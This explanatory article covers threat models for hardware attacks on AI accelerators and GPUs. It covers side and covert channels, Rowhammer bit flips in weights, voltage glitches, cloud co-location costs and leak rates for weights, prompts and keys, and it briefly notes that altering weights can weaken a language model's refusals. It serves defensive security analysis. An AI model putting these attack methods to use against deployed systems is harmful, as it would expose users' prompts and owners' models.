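# Threat models for hardware-level attacks on AI accelerators

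## How AI accelerators leak data and suffer faults

An AI accelerator is a chip that runs neural networks much faster than an ordinary processor. Neural networks mostly multiply and add large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does many thousands of these operations at once. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large language models in data centers, but phones, cars and cameras contain smaller ones. Attackers may want to steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which can cost millions of dollars to produce, or users' prompts, which can contain medical or financial details. They may also want to falsify the chip's output, for example when it helps to steer a car.

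A hardware-level attack exploits the physical or microarchitectural behavior of a chip, its memory or its links, rather than only a software bug. Microarchitecture is the chip's internal organization, meaning the caches, queues and counters that programs use without seeing them. Some attacks read a secret from a signal the chip gives off unintentionally, such as the time a job takes or the current the chip draws. Others disturb the chip so that it stores or computes a wrong value. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) traces many of these weaknesses to the way circuits work rather than to mistakes in a particular design, so a vendor cannot simply remove them.

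### Accelerators and their memory

A data-center GPU is a card or module in a server, called the host, which has its own processor (CPU) and main memory. NVIDIA makes most of these GPUs, and *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) puts its share of the accelerator market at about 92%. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues) found that security research has also concentrated on GPUs and paid little attention to Google's Tensor Processing Units or to the newer chips for language models. A lack of published attacks on one of those less-studied chips is therefore weak evidence that the chip is safe.

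A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user configures. Cloud companies rent out FPGAs, and the customer loads a circuit design instead of a program. A customer can therefore build a circuit that measures small changes in the chip's supply voltage. If somebody else's neural network is running on the same chip, those changes partly reflect the network's work.

Neural processing units (NPUs) are chips, or blocks within a larger chip, that run neural networks on local ("edge") devices rather than in a data center. Many edge accelerators have no memory of their own. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2026 survey of secure accelerator designs by Wang, Huang and colleagues, contrasts NVIDIA's and AMD's GPUs, which have physically separate memory, with accelerators that share main memory with the CPU. According to the survey, a compromised operating system can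 reach a running task's data more easily when memory is shared. The owner of an edge device can also physically open it, which few data center customers can do with the hardware they use.

GPU memory comes in two main forms, GDDR and HBM (High Bandwidth Memory). GDDR chips sit on the circuit board around the GPU, and workstation cards such as the RTX 6000 Ada use them, as Wevolver's *HBM2 vs GDDR6* explains. The largest data-center accelerators use HBM, a stack of memory dies inside the same package as the GPU. HBM sits in the package because one stack needs more than 1,000 wires to the processor, which is more than a circuit board has room for, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*. GDDR is much easier for an attacker to probe, because its wires run across the board while HBM's are inside the package. Lee and colleagues note that some threat models therefore trust HBM as if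 it were part of the processor.

### One request from start to finish

The most valuable data, the model's weights, is in place before any request arrives. When a service starts, the host copies the weights from main memory into GPU memory over PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its add-in cards. They stay there for as long as the service runs, as Jain and colleagues describe, and the GPU reads them on every pass but never changes them. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each needs about 140 GB. DeepSeek R1, a large open-weight model, has 670 GB of weights by the figures in *BOOST* (2026), a paper on GPU memory. NVIDIA (2025) lists 180 GB of memory for its B200 accelerator, so R1 would need at least four B200s for the weights alone. When a model is split across GPUs, they must keep passing partial results to each other, over NVLink (NVIDIA's own link between GPUs) within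 a rack and over a network between racks.

When a user sends a prompt, it arrives in the host's main memory, where a program on the CPU splits it into tokens (words or parts of words). The driver, the software through which the host controls the GPU, writes a list of commands into a buffer and alerts the GPU with a signal called a doorbell. The GPU then fetches the commands and dispatches each one to the right engine. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) describes this path in detail. A copy engine moves the tokens across PCIe into GPU memory by direct memory access (DMA), so the CPU does not handle each byte. The streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the GPU's compute units, do the arithmetic.

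The SMs first process the whole prompt at once, in a stage called prefill. Each layer of the network turns its input into intermediate results, or activations, which feed the next layer and are soon replaced by new ones. The model also computes sets of numbers called keys and values for every token, and *RoMe* (2025) describes how the KV cache stores them so that the GPU need not recompute them at each step. In the next stage, decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time and reads its weights from GPU memory again for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that for a 70-billion-weight model, reading the 140 GB of weights at 2 terabytes per second takes 70 milliseconds, while the calculation itself takes about half a millisecond.

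The accelerator spends nearly all of its time moving data, in an order that hardly varies from token to token. Jain and colleagues argue that this regularity helps attackers, because someone who captures raw memory or bus traffic can work out from the data alone where one layer ends and the next begins. On its way to the SMs, the data also passes through smaller, faster memories, including the L2 cache, which holds 50 MB on NVIDIA's H100. This cache serves the entire GPU, so when two customers share a GPU, their workloads can interfere with each other there.

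The KV cache derives from the prompt and is just as sensitive. It is also large, at 1 GB per user for DeepSeek R1 with a context of about 32,000 tokens, according to *BOOST*. *FlashAccel* (2026) explains that serving software keeps the cache in memory after the answer is complete, in case a later request can reuse it. *LMCache* (2025), a system for managing these caches, can fetch them from host memory or a remote disk, so an operator who secures only the GPU may be leaving traces of users' conversations in both places. The answer's new tokens cross PCIe back into host memory, and the CPU turns them into text and sends it to the user.

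### Ways of sharing a GPU

A GPU that serves one light workload is idle much of the time, so operators often split it between workloads. NVIDIA offers several ways to do this, which differ greatly in what they isolate.

| Mode | What it separates | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-device assignment | The entire GPU, for one customer at a time | Often the host, the network and the power supply; the GPU itself, with the next customer |
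| Time-slicing between containers | Turns on the compute units | Memory capacity, caches, the driver, the effects of a crash |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Address spaces | Compute units, caches, memory bandwidth, the effects of a crash |
| Time-sliced virtual GPU (vGPU) | A fixed block of memory for each virtual machine, crashes, turns on the compute units | The compute units and caches, one user after another |
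| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Compute units, cache banks, memory controllers, a block of memory | Some address-translation hardware, the power supply and, between containers, the driver |

Systems usually assign whole devices by default. Many operators use Kubernetes to place containers (packaged programs that share one operating system) on machines, and a typical Kubernetes request gives exclusive access to a GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*.

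The term "time-slicing" covers two different products. NVIDIA states that containers sharing a GPU through time-slicing have no memory or fault isolation from each other, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* gives a similar warning. A time-sliced vGPU, by contrast, belongs to a virtual machine, and its memory stays reserved until the operator destroys the vGPU. NVIDIA describes the vGPU's memory and fault isolation as strong. If a vendor's document promises only "time-sliced GPUs", readers can't tell which level of isolation they would get.

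The containers described as having "no memory isolation" seem to lack a guaranteed share of the memory and protection from each other's crashes. One container should still not be able to read another's data just by trying addresses, because each GPU context, the counterpart of a process on a CPU, has its own address space, according to NVIDIA's MIG guide.

Under MPS, programs run on the GPU at the same time, and two of them may share an SM. Their address spaces are separate, but a fatal error in one program affects all the programs on that GPU, according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*. An MPS server normally accepts programs from only one user account. A multi-user setting is available, but NVIDIA says it removes isolation between users. MPS therefore suits cooperating programs from one customer but provides poor isolation between unrelated customers.

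MIG divides the hardware itself into at most seven instances. On a 40 GB A100, for example, the operator builds instances from eight 5 GB memory slices and seven compute slices. Each instance has its own cache banks, memory controllers and path to memory, so one customer's heavy traffic should not slow another's. A vGPU can also run on a MIG instance, which gives it both kinds of separation. The division is incomplete, however. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) cites work on the last-level TLB, a cache of recent address translations. MIG did not properly partition this cache, so two programs in different instances could use it to communicate.

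### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing, power draw or electromagnetic emission, that reveals something about a computation.

An attacker can exploit contention without special equipment, by running a program that competes with another for the same part of a machine and measures its own delays. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes an example in the GH200, an NVIDIA module that closely couples a CPU and a GPU. The GPU counts how often it accesses each region of host memory, and when a count reaches a threshold, the driver moves the data into GPU memory, where access is faster. Because the pool of counters is finite, a spy whose own data moves late, or fails to move, can infer that another program has probably been using up counters or keeping the driver busy. Running the two programs in separate MIG instances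 did not help, as the pool still ran out at roughly 360 to 380 memory pages, the same range as when they shared an undivided GPU.

The same mechanism can serve as a covert channel, a hidden link between two cooperating programs. One program fills the counters or leaves them alone, and the other reads the result as a 1 or a 0. In *PAGE404* this link carried about 8,500 bits per second. That rate depends on both programs cooperating, so it doesn't measure how fast an attacker could steal data from a victim. Against unwilling victims, Nazaraliyev and colleagues could tell ten GPU programs apart with 94% accuracy, provided the programs used ordinary host memory. In a separate test, they estimated how many tokens a language model was processing with an average error of 4.6. These attacks reveal which program is running and how long a prompt is, but not the prompt's text.

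Power draw can also reveal data, because a circuit draws more current when more of its transistors switch, and how many switch depends on the numbers passing through. For example, a multiplier draws less current when it receives a run of zeros than when its inputs vary, because it barely changes state. An attacker who records the current over many runs with known inputs can sometimes infer the model's weights. This used to require a probe on the board, but Lee and colleagues point to later attacks that read the signal remotely through a chip's power-monitoring software interface.

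The same currents also produce electromagnetic emissions, which an attacker can record with a small coil near the unopened chip. Because a network's layers differ in size and type of computation, the recording may show a distinct burst for each layer, allowing the attacker to count them.

The amount of detail in these signals depends on the chip. On some microcontrollers, a single operation takes longer for some values than for others, so its timing reveals the data. Accelerators mostly use dedicated circuits that finish in a fixed number of cycles, which leaves the attacker with coarser information, such as the time a whole layer takes. Hundreds of calculations also overlap, which obscures the signals further. Lee and colleagues consider this a real obstacle for attackers, but add that coarse leaks can still pose significant risks.

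Leftover data is the simplest leak to understand. Memory chips keep their contents for a while after the power goes off, so in a cold-boot attack someone moves a memory module from one machine to another and reads it. Leftover data can also leak through software, without physical access, when a program receives memory that an earlier program used and nobody cleared.

### Faults

Fault injection means deliberately causing errors in a chip or memory. The two most important methods here target different parts of the machine.

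Rowhammer is an attack that flips bits in memory. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, in long rows, and activating one row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. By repeatedly activating the neighboring rows, an attacker can use ordinary software to flip bits in a row they have no right to access. A single flip can greatly affect a neural network. For example, if a weight of 0.5 is stored in the common 16-bit floating-point format with five exponent bits, flipping the highest exponent bit changes the exponent from −1 to 15 and the weight to 32,768. The GPU loads the weights once and then only reads them, so the wrong value can distort the output of every later request until someone reloads the model.

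A voltage glitch corrupts a calculation while it is running. Logic circuits slow down when their supply voltage drops, but the clock does not. During a short, well-timed drop, an adder may not finish before the next clock tick, and the chip stores a half-finished sum. Once the voltage recovers, the chip computes correctly again. The attacker usually needs access to the board. On a shared FPGA, however, a co-tenant (another customer whose code runs on the same physical machine or chip) can load a circuit that disturbs the common power supply.

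### ECC, IOMMU, TEE and attestation

An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits alongside the data so that the memory system can tell whether a bit has flipped. The usual kind corrects one wrong bit in a group and detects two. Engineers designed it for random errors, and an attacker who causes enough flips in the same group can defeat it.

The IOMMU limits which parts of host memory a device such as a GPU can reach, which is necessary because DMA bypasses the CPU. To access host memory, the GPU sends a virtual address, which the IOMMU translates into a physical address using a table. Nazaraliyev and colleagues describe systems with address translation services, where the GPU caches recent translations and uses them to address host memory directly. The IOMMU protects host memory from the GPU but does not protect GPU memory from the host.

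A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep data secret even from the machine's administrator. On a CPU, it is often a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. NVIDIA extended the idea to GPUs with its Hopper generation, calling it confidential computing. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that a GPU needs code and data in plaintext in its own memory while it computes. The design therefore encrypts traffic to the GPU and blocks outside access to that memory. On the later Blackwell generation, the encryption covers PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). NVIDIA's guarantees do not cover an administrator shutting down the machine or someone cutting open the chip package.

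Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which device and software are running. A customer checks it before sending any secrets. Gu and colleagues report that the factory burns a unique key into each H100, where only one security processor can read it. They also report that the chip signs its statement with a key derived from identities in the silicon. Without this check, an administrator could use an attack cataloged by Wang and colleagues, sending the customer's job to a fake GPU that exists only in software and watching everything the job does.

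### Why an attack needs a threat model

A threat model specifies what is protected, where the attacker is, what the attacker can do and which attacks are excluded. Published attacks and defenses differ on all of these points. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) observe in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI systems, that these differences make it hard to judge whether an attack is relevant in a given setting. For example, an attack that recovers a model's weights with a probe on an open circuit board threatens a company that sells cameras with the model inside. A company that rents servers in a guarded building has much less reason to worry about this attack from other customers, unless they can read the same signal through software.

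*PAGE404* led to this kind of dispute. Nazaraliyev and colleagues assumed tenants in separate MIG instances, each in its own container, under one common driver, and an attacker without administrator rights. They consider this the strongest isolation available on the GH200, because NVIDIA's vGPU does not support machines with Arm processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not regard them as a security issue, arguing that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack does not require a shared NVLink. Neither side disputes the measurements. A customer who rents part of a GH200 needs to know whether the provider ever puts strangers under the same driver, and only the provider can answer that.

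## Stating what is protected and where the attacker stands

A written threat model makes disagreements like the one over *PAGE404* visible at once. It needs five fields:

- Asset: the data or function worth protecting, and where it is.
- Attacker's goal: what the attacker wants to do with the asset.
- Attacker's position: the access the attacker starts with.
- Setting: the hardware, the way customers share it, and the protections in use.
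- Exclusions: the attacks and attackers that the model leaves out, with a reason for each.

Each combination of asset, goal and attacker position is a separate case. A company with three assets, two goals for each and four attacker positions has up to 24 cases, though many need only one line because the attacker can't reach the asset from that position. Once the form is complete, evaluators express the time, skill and equipment an attack takes as a separate attack-potential score.

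Few papers use these headings, but the careful ones contain the same information. In *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*, Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues (2015) tested how easily an attacker can get onto a victim's server. They assumed that the cloud provider is honest and that the attacker uses the same interface as any customer, knows nothing about how the provider places virtual machines, and has unlimited accounts but a limited budget. They argued that no provider can withstand an attacker with limitless resources, so the useful question is what an attack costs. A reader who disagrees with one of these assumptions can see which results depend on it.

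### What the attacker wants

An accelerator holds assets other than weights and prompts. Wang and colleagues also count program code and page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (Das, Khan and colleagues, 2026) adds the chip's scheduling rules and its quantization metadata. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, and the metadata includes scaling factors, each of which multiplies a whole group of weights. One wrong scaling factor distorts every weight in its group, so scaling factors deserve their own line in the asset field.

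The field should also name the asset's owner. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish the model's owner, the platform's owner and the person who sends a query, among others. In a data center these are often three different parties, and each may need protection from the others. In a security camera, the buyer owns the chip and the pictures while the manufacturer owns the model, so the manufacturer has to defend its weights against its customers.

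An attacker needs the least data to learn a model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. A few dozen numbers describe it, and coarse signals such as the duration of each layer may be enough to recover them. An attacker who can only tell which of ten known programs is running learns at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A secret model's architecture may interest a competitor, and it also helps an attacker choose which measurements to make next. Recovering the architecture of an open-weight model is worthless because it is already public.

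Copying the weights demands the most of an attacker, who needs either bulk access to memory or a very large number of measurements, usually with equipment near the chip. An approximate copy is sometimes enough, because many models still work well with their weights rounded to four bits instead of the usual 16.

Prompts and answers are small, but the attacker needs access to the hardware handling them during processing or soon after. Unlike the weights, a prompt leaves only temporary traces in memory. Someone who gains access on Tuesday may find Monday's conversations gone, unless the operator keeps old caches on disk.

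An attacker who wants to corrupt results has to change data but may not need to read any. Flipping a single bit can be enough, as in the earlier example of a weight that grew from 0.5 to 32,768. Das and colleagues distinguish general corruption of the output from targeted manipulation and from slow degradation that nobody notices. A lucky bit flip is enough for general corruption, but targeted manipulation is much harder because the attacker must know which bit produces the desired answer and where it is in physical memory. This usually requires knowing the model first.

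An attacker can stop the service without obtaining any secrets. *Kumo* (2026) simulates serverless clouds, where customers upload small programs and the provider decides which machine runs them. It models attackers who send only valid requests, but so many that the victim's requests wait in a queue, finish late or fail. No machine crashes and the network never overloads, so defenses that look for malformed requests or floods of traffic may miss the attack.

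The last goal is to remove limits that the maker built in. A car owner may want a driving feature that the manufacturer sells by subscription, and a drone owner may want to fly where the software blocks flight. The attacker typically owns the device and has plenty of time with it. The attacker may need only to cause one wrong result when the chip checks the signature on its software, or to extract one 256-bit secret key. A language model's refusals are also a limit, and someone who can alter the weights may be able to weaken them.

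### How long a leak takes

The size of an asset matters because many hardware leaks are slow. A model with 70 billion weights that takes up 140 GB contains 1.12 trillion bits. A 1,000-token prompt takes up only 16,000 bits if each token is stored in 16 bits, enough for a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. Dividing an asset's size by the leak's data rate gives the minimum time needed to extract it.

| Data rate | 70 billion weights, 16 bits each | The same weights, 4 bits each | 1,000-token prompt | 256-bit key |
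|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,500 bits per second | 4.2 years | 1 year | 2 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 70,590 bits per second | 184 days | 46 days | 0.2 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| 20 GB per second | 7 seconds | 2 seconds | Under a microsecond | Under a microsecond |

The slowest rate comes from the link that Nazaraliyev and colleagues built between two MIG instances on a GH200. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) reached 70,590 bits per second between two GPUs by creating and timing congestion on NVLink. The third rate, the bandwidth of a single first-generation NVLink link, represents any attacker who can copy memory directly, such as an administrator of a machine without a TEE.

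The two slower rates are for covert channels, which need a cooperating sender. To leak the weights, the sender would have to be a program that can already read them, such as a tampered library inside the serving software. That program would need a covert channel only if the operator had blocked or was watching its network connection. Otherwise, it could send the full 140 GB over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection in 19 minutes.

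Without such a sender, stealing the weights over the GH200 link would probably take far longer than 4.2 years, if it worked at all. Zhang and colleagues obtained the NVLink rate by running both programs in the same virtual machine. They state that an attacker in a separate virtual machine can't cause this congestion, so the 184-day figure doesn't apply to such an attacker.

The slow channels also introduce errors. On the GH200 link 1.5% of bits were wrong, and on the NVLink link 4.78% were. If the errors fall independently, the first rate corrupts about a fifth of all 16-bit weights (1 − 0.985¹⁶ ≈ 21%) and the second corrupts more than half. The sender would have to add redundant bits so that the receiver could correct the errors, which would lower the useful rate further.

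For comparison, *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024) measured a leak from a victim that did not cooperate. The attack ran on Google Cloud Run, a serverless platform, and targeted a flawed implementation of ECDSA, a method of signing data. Each signature uses a secret random number called a nonce, and an attacker who learns enough about these nonces can work out the signing key. The attack recovered a median of 81% of the nonce bits in an average of 19 seconds. A nonce has a few hundred bits, so the victim leaked roughly 10 to 25 bits per second, counting a single nonce.

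At 20 bits per second, extracting the 70 billion weights would take almost 1,800 years, and extracting the prompt would take 13 minutes. This comparison is only about speed. The attack relied on monitoring a CPU's cache, which revealed the secret because the flawed program accessed different parts of memory depending on the secret's value. Weights in an ordinary matrix multiplication don't affect which parts of memory the program accesses, so the same method would not reveal them at any speed.

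For large models, a slow leak threatens prompts and keys much more than weights. Limiting how much data can leave a server therefore protects the weights well but does almost nothing to protect a key. For small models, even a slow leak can expose the weights. A network of five million one-byte weights, a plausible size for a camera, would pass through even the 8,500-bit-per-second channel in 78 minutes.

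### Where the attacker stands

The position field records what the attacker can do before the attack begins. The positions below are listed roughly from farthest from the hardware to closest.

| Position | How an attacker gets there | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Network user | Opens an account with the service | Sending requests, seeing the answers and timing them |
| Unprivileged code | Rents a container, submits a job to a shared cluster or exploits a bug in a service | Running programs on the accelerator without administrator rights |
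| Co-tenant | Rents capacity and lands on the victim's machine or chip | Competing with the victim for hardware and measuring the delays |
| Host administrator | Works for the provider, steals a login or breaks out of a virtual machine | Controlling the driver and the host's memory, and reading nearly everything if there is no TEE |
| Brief physical access | Visits as a technician or cleaner, or reaches an unattended device | A few minutes to plug something in or remove a part |
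| Lasting physical access | Steals the device, repairs it or works in the data center | Days or weeks of measurements, with equipment attached to the board |
| Owner | Buys the device | The same, without any need to hide, and with spare units to practice on |
| Supplier | Designs, manufactures or ships a component | Altering the hardware before the customer receives it |

An attacker further down the table doesn't necessarily have all the powers listed above. A phone's owner can open it but may lack administrator rights because the manufacturer locked the software. A supplier can hide a malicious circuit in a chip and have no access to that chip afterwards. Das and colleagues also count vendors that sell circuit designs to chipmakers as suppliers, so the supplier may be a company the customer has never heard of.

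Other classifications order attackers differently. Banerjee and colleagues use four levels and rank an attacker who observes hardware counters or runs code beside the victim above one who controls the operating system. The table here puts the co-tenant lower because anyone who can pay to rent capacity can try to become one. Labels such as "privileged" or "level 3" can therefore mean different things in different threat models, so comparing two models requires reading their definitions.

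"Administrator" is especially easy to misread, because a cloud customer is normally the administrator of a rented virtual machine but has no rights over the host beneath it. Even with only this control, an attacker can gain an advantage. Zhang and colleagues point out that major clouds let customers install any version of the GPU driver, so an attacker can install an old one that still exposes NVLink's traffic counters to ordinary programs. A threat model that excludes "attackers with administrator rights" should therefore specify which machine those rights apply to.

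An attacker's position can change during an attack. Banerjee and colleagues sketch a chain that begins with a network user who sends a manipulated prompt. The prompt triggers a bug in a software library, the bug causes repeated accesses to the same memory rows, and the resulting Rowhammer flips change the model's weights. No single step would let a network user change the weights. *GPUBreach*, a 2026 attack that Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite, changes the attacker's position more literally by using Rowhammer to corrupt a GPU's page tables, which gives an ordinary program higher privileges.

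A company may exclude its provider's administrators from the threat model because it trusts them, but that exclusion doesn't cover a co-tenant who gains an administrator's powers. An attack that requires administrator rights may also matter to a cloud customer if a different attack can supply those rights. Both attacks must then work on the same machine, with the same type of memory and the same settings, and separate papers often use different hardware. The form should record the attacker's starting position and list each later step with the evidence for it.

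### How attackers become co-tenants

A threat model should specify how two customers share hardware. They may have different chips in the same server, use one chip at the same time, or use one chip in turn. Amazon's rented FPGAs provide examples of the first and third. Each server held eight FPGA boards, and *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (2022) describes a trial in which researchers rented 24 boards for a day and used PCIe slowdowns to work out which ones were close together in a server. According to *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (2020), two successive Amazon customers could receive the same FPGA, but the industry did not yet offer one FPGA to two customers at once.

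An attacker with no influence over placement can still rent many machines and hope. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of landing on a server that the victim uses, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all miss is (1−p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1−p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and 200 attempts, this comes to 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Varadarajan and colleagues used this formula as a benchmark, with p as the share of the data center's servers that host a victim's machine. Ten victim machines spread over 1,000 servers give the 1% above. At the time, the cheapest virtual machine cost $0.026 an hour, so 200 cost $5.20 if the attacker could check them all within an hour. The researchers chose 1,000 servers to favor the attacker, as even Amazon's smallest data centers reportedly had 50,000. With 50,000 servers, the same 200 attempts have only a 4% chance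 of success, and an attacker needs about 10,000 attempts, or $261, to get back to 87%. That price is still low, but limits on new accounts might be an obstacle.

Clouds don't place virtual machines at random, and this has mostly helped attackers. In at least 190 runs on each of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, Varadarajan and colleagues found launch strategies that succeeded up to ten times as often as random placement would have. On Heroku, a service for hosting web applications, they started 30 copies of each of two applications a few minutes apart. The two applications shared a physical machine in six of ten attempts, at no cost.

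*Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger study on Google Cloud Run, with one attacker account and two victim accounts in each of three US data centers. When the attacker launched 4,800 instances without any strategy, it shared no server with the victim in four of the six combinations of victim and data center. In the other two, it shared servers with 81% and 100% of the victim's instances. Cloud Run tends to keep each account on a particular set of servers, so the outcome depended mainly on whether the attacker's set overlapped with the victim's.

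These results show the limits of the formula. If the 4,800 launches had been independent, a 0.1% chance of success on each would have given a 99% chance of at least one success. Launches from one account are closer to a single attempt repeated 4,800 times. Multiplying by the number of attempts without checking how the provider places them can give an estimate that is far too high or far too low.

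Zhao and colleagues then exploited the way Cloud Run moves a busy program onto additional servers. They always reached at least one victim instance, and on average reached 61% to 100% of the victim instances, at a cost of $23 to $27 per data center. In the largest data center, they found at least 1,702 servers and occupied 904 of them at once. Google treated the report as an abuse risk and passed it to its Trust & Safety team.

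Sharing a server with a victim was no harder on Azure Functions, Microsoft's serverless service. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) tried five times and succeeded every time, using 64 small programs that spread over 230 machines on average. Their Azure experiments cost less than $25 in total. Microsoft did not classify the finding as a vulnerability and pointed out that it already has defenses against side channels. Shao and colleagues replied that those defenses don't address placement. Both can be right, since sharing a server does no harm by itself and an attacker still has to extract something.

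*From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports that cloud vendors have generally doubted that attackers can manage both steps. The placement studies make the first step hard to doubt for serverless CPU services. The second step is less settled, but the ECDSA attack on Cloud Run succeeded in a public cloud despite noise from other customers' programs.

The researchers usually controlled the victim's account as well. On Azure, both accounts ran a program that identified its server, so the researchers could compare the results to see when they had succeeded. A real attacker has no such program in the victim's account and needs some other sign. Varadarajan and colleagues found a way to recognize a victim's web server through its public interface, even behind a load balancer, but this adds work that the $25 price doesn't include.

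The bigger gap is that the Cloud Run and Azure studies placed ordinary CPU programs, and neither put an attacker on the same GPU as a chosen victim. The GPU attacks assume this step is possible. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite earlier work on co-location, and Zhang and colleagues rented one Google machine with four GPUs and created both the attacker's and the victim's virtual machines inside it. Their measurements are valid for two parties who share the hardware, but they don't show how often strangers share it.

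It is unclear whether GPUs make placement easier or harder. A provider has fewer GPU servers than CPU servers, which raises p, but GPUs cost much more per hour, and providers often limit how many a new customer can rent. At an assumed price of $2 per hour, 200 attempts would cost $400 instead of $5.20. Since cloud systems usually assign whole GPUs, a successful attacker would most likely get a different GPU in the victim's server, which is enough for only some attacks.

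Providers can make co-location less likely just by changing where they place customers. Shao and colleagues designed a scheduler that keeps each customer on as few servers as possible and avoids mixing customers. In a simulation with 20 attacking accounts, it cut the attackers' success rate from 100% to 20%. Customers who want certainty can rent a dedicated server, but the researchers estimated that the cheapest one on Amazon for a small serverless workload costs $323 a month, compared with $17 for the shared service. The price difference is far smaller for a company that already rents every GPU in a server, since it doesn't share that server with other customers.

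### The form for a model on rented GPUs

Consider a company that sells access to its own fine-tuned version of an open 70-billion-parameter model. It rents virtual machines from a cloud provider, each with two whole GPUs in an eight-GPU server. The company has not turned on confidential computing. A first version of its form might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | The fine-tuned weights, in GPU memory and on disk; users' prompts and answers, including KV caches in GPU and host memory; login and signing keys; correct answers; an available service |
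| Attacker's goal | Copy the weights; read other users' prompts; steal keys; change answers; stop the service |
| Attacker's position | A network user with a paid account; a co-tenant with other GPUs in the same server; the next customer to rent the same GPUs |
| Setting | Whole GPUs with HBM and ECC; one virtual machine per customer; no TEE; the company chooses its own GPU driver |
| Exclusions | The provider's administrators and technicians, whom the company trusts under its contract; suppliers, whose chips it has no means to inspect; learning the architecture, which is public |

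A paying user who wants the weights can only send requests and read answers, and would first need a bug that lets them run code. The same user can slow the service down without a bug, so limiting requests per account should be a high priority for the company. The next customer on the same GPUs is a danger only if data remains in memory, so the risk depends on how the provider clears it. To assess the risk from the neighbor in the same server, the company needs to know what its GPUs share with the other six. Zhang and colleagues could observe a victim's traffic patterns from another virtual machine only because NVLink connected the two machines' GPUs.

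The company should ask the provider whether other customers use the rest of the server, whether NVLink connects their GPUs to the company's, and who clears GPU memory between customers and when. If the provider doesn't answer, the company should record the cautious assumption that other customers share the server and that GPU memory is not cleared between customers.

A change in the setting can add or remove attackers. To save money, the company might run several containers on each GPU through GKE, Google's Kubernetes service. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* explains that the customer sets the maximum number of containers per GPU. The containers on a GPU come from the company's own cluster, so a co-tenant can be hostile only if the company runs other people's code or someone has already broken into one of its containers. As soon as the company lets users upload their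 own programs, the position field has to include "co-tenant on the same GPU".

The exclusions deserve the most scrutiny because they can hide a serious risk. Trusting the provider's staff may be reasonable for a chatbot that recommends recipes, but a hospital that sends patient records to the same service might not accept it. The company would then have to move administrators into the position field and turn on confidential computing. Confidential computing alone wouldn't cover technicians with physical access. Wang and colleagues found that many TEE designs for accelerators don't encrypt the accelerator's memory and so can't withstand physical attacks. If the company later ships the model on a machine for the hospital's own server room, it can no longer exclude physical attacks, because the customer now has the hardware.

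## What co-tenants and remote users can learn from data-center GPUs

A network user, the attacker with the least access, can learn from the hardware only through the few effects inside the chip that are large enough to notice despite the network's random delays.

### What a network user can time

Averaging many measurements reduces network noise, but slowly. If response times have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n response times has a standard error of σ/√n. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) reports a σ of about 30,000 processor cycles, or 15 microseconds, between two machines one Ethernet hop apart. After 1,000 measurements, the standard error is 30,000/√1,000, or about 950 cycles. A hardware effect of 20,000 cycles is easy to detect at that noise level, but one of 150 cycles is not. To detect the smaller effect equally well, an attacker would need (20,000/150)²,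 or almost 18,000, times as many measurements.

Both of these effects exist in Intel processors. The smaller one is roughly the extra time that the AVX-512 vector unit needs after the processor has powered it down, and an earlier remote attack, NetSpectre, relied on it. The larger one comes from AMX (Advanced Matrix Extensions), an AI accelerator built into the cores of Intel's Xeon server processors since the fourth generation. Operators use AMX to run neural networks without a GPU. To save energy, the processor powers AMX down in stages when it is idle, a technique called power gating. The next multiplication takes 50 cycles if the unit is still fully powered, and 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles after progressively longer idle periods.

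Kalyanapu and colleagues combined this delay with Spectre, a class of flaws in which a processor predicts which instructions come next and briefly runs some that it shouldn't. In their attack, those instructions wake AMX only if a chosen bit in the server's memory is 1, which makes the server answer the attacker's next request faster. The attack leaked one bit every 15 seconds across the single hop, on a working network that carried tens of terabytes a day. With AVX-512 in place of AMX, it leaked about one bit every 12 days. Using AMX, leaking a 256-bit key would take 64 minutes if the attacker already knew where in memory to look.

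In principle, this attack can read anything in the server program's memory, including prompts. However, the server must already contain code with a Spectre flaw that leads to an AMX instruction, and outsiders must be able to trigger it. The researchers assumed that such code exists. They tested only the one-hop network, and σ is probably larger across the internet. They suggest the matrix units in GPUs could leak in a similar way, but they measured only AMX.

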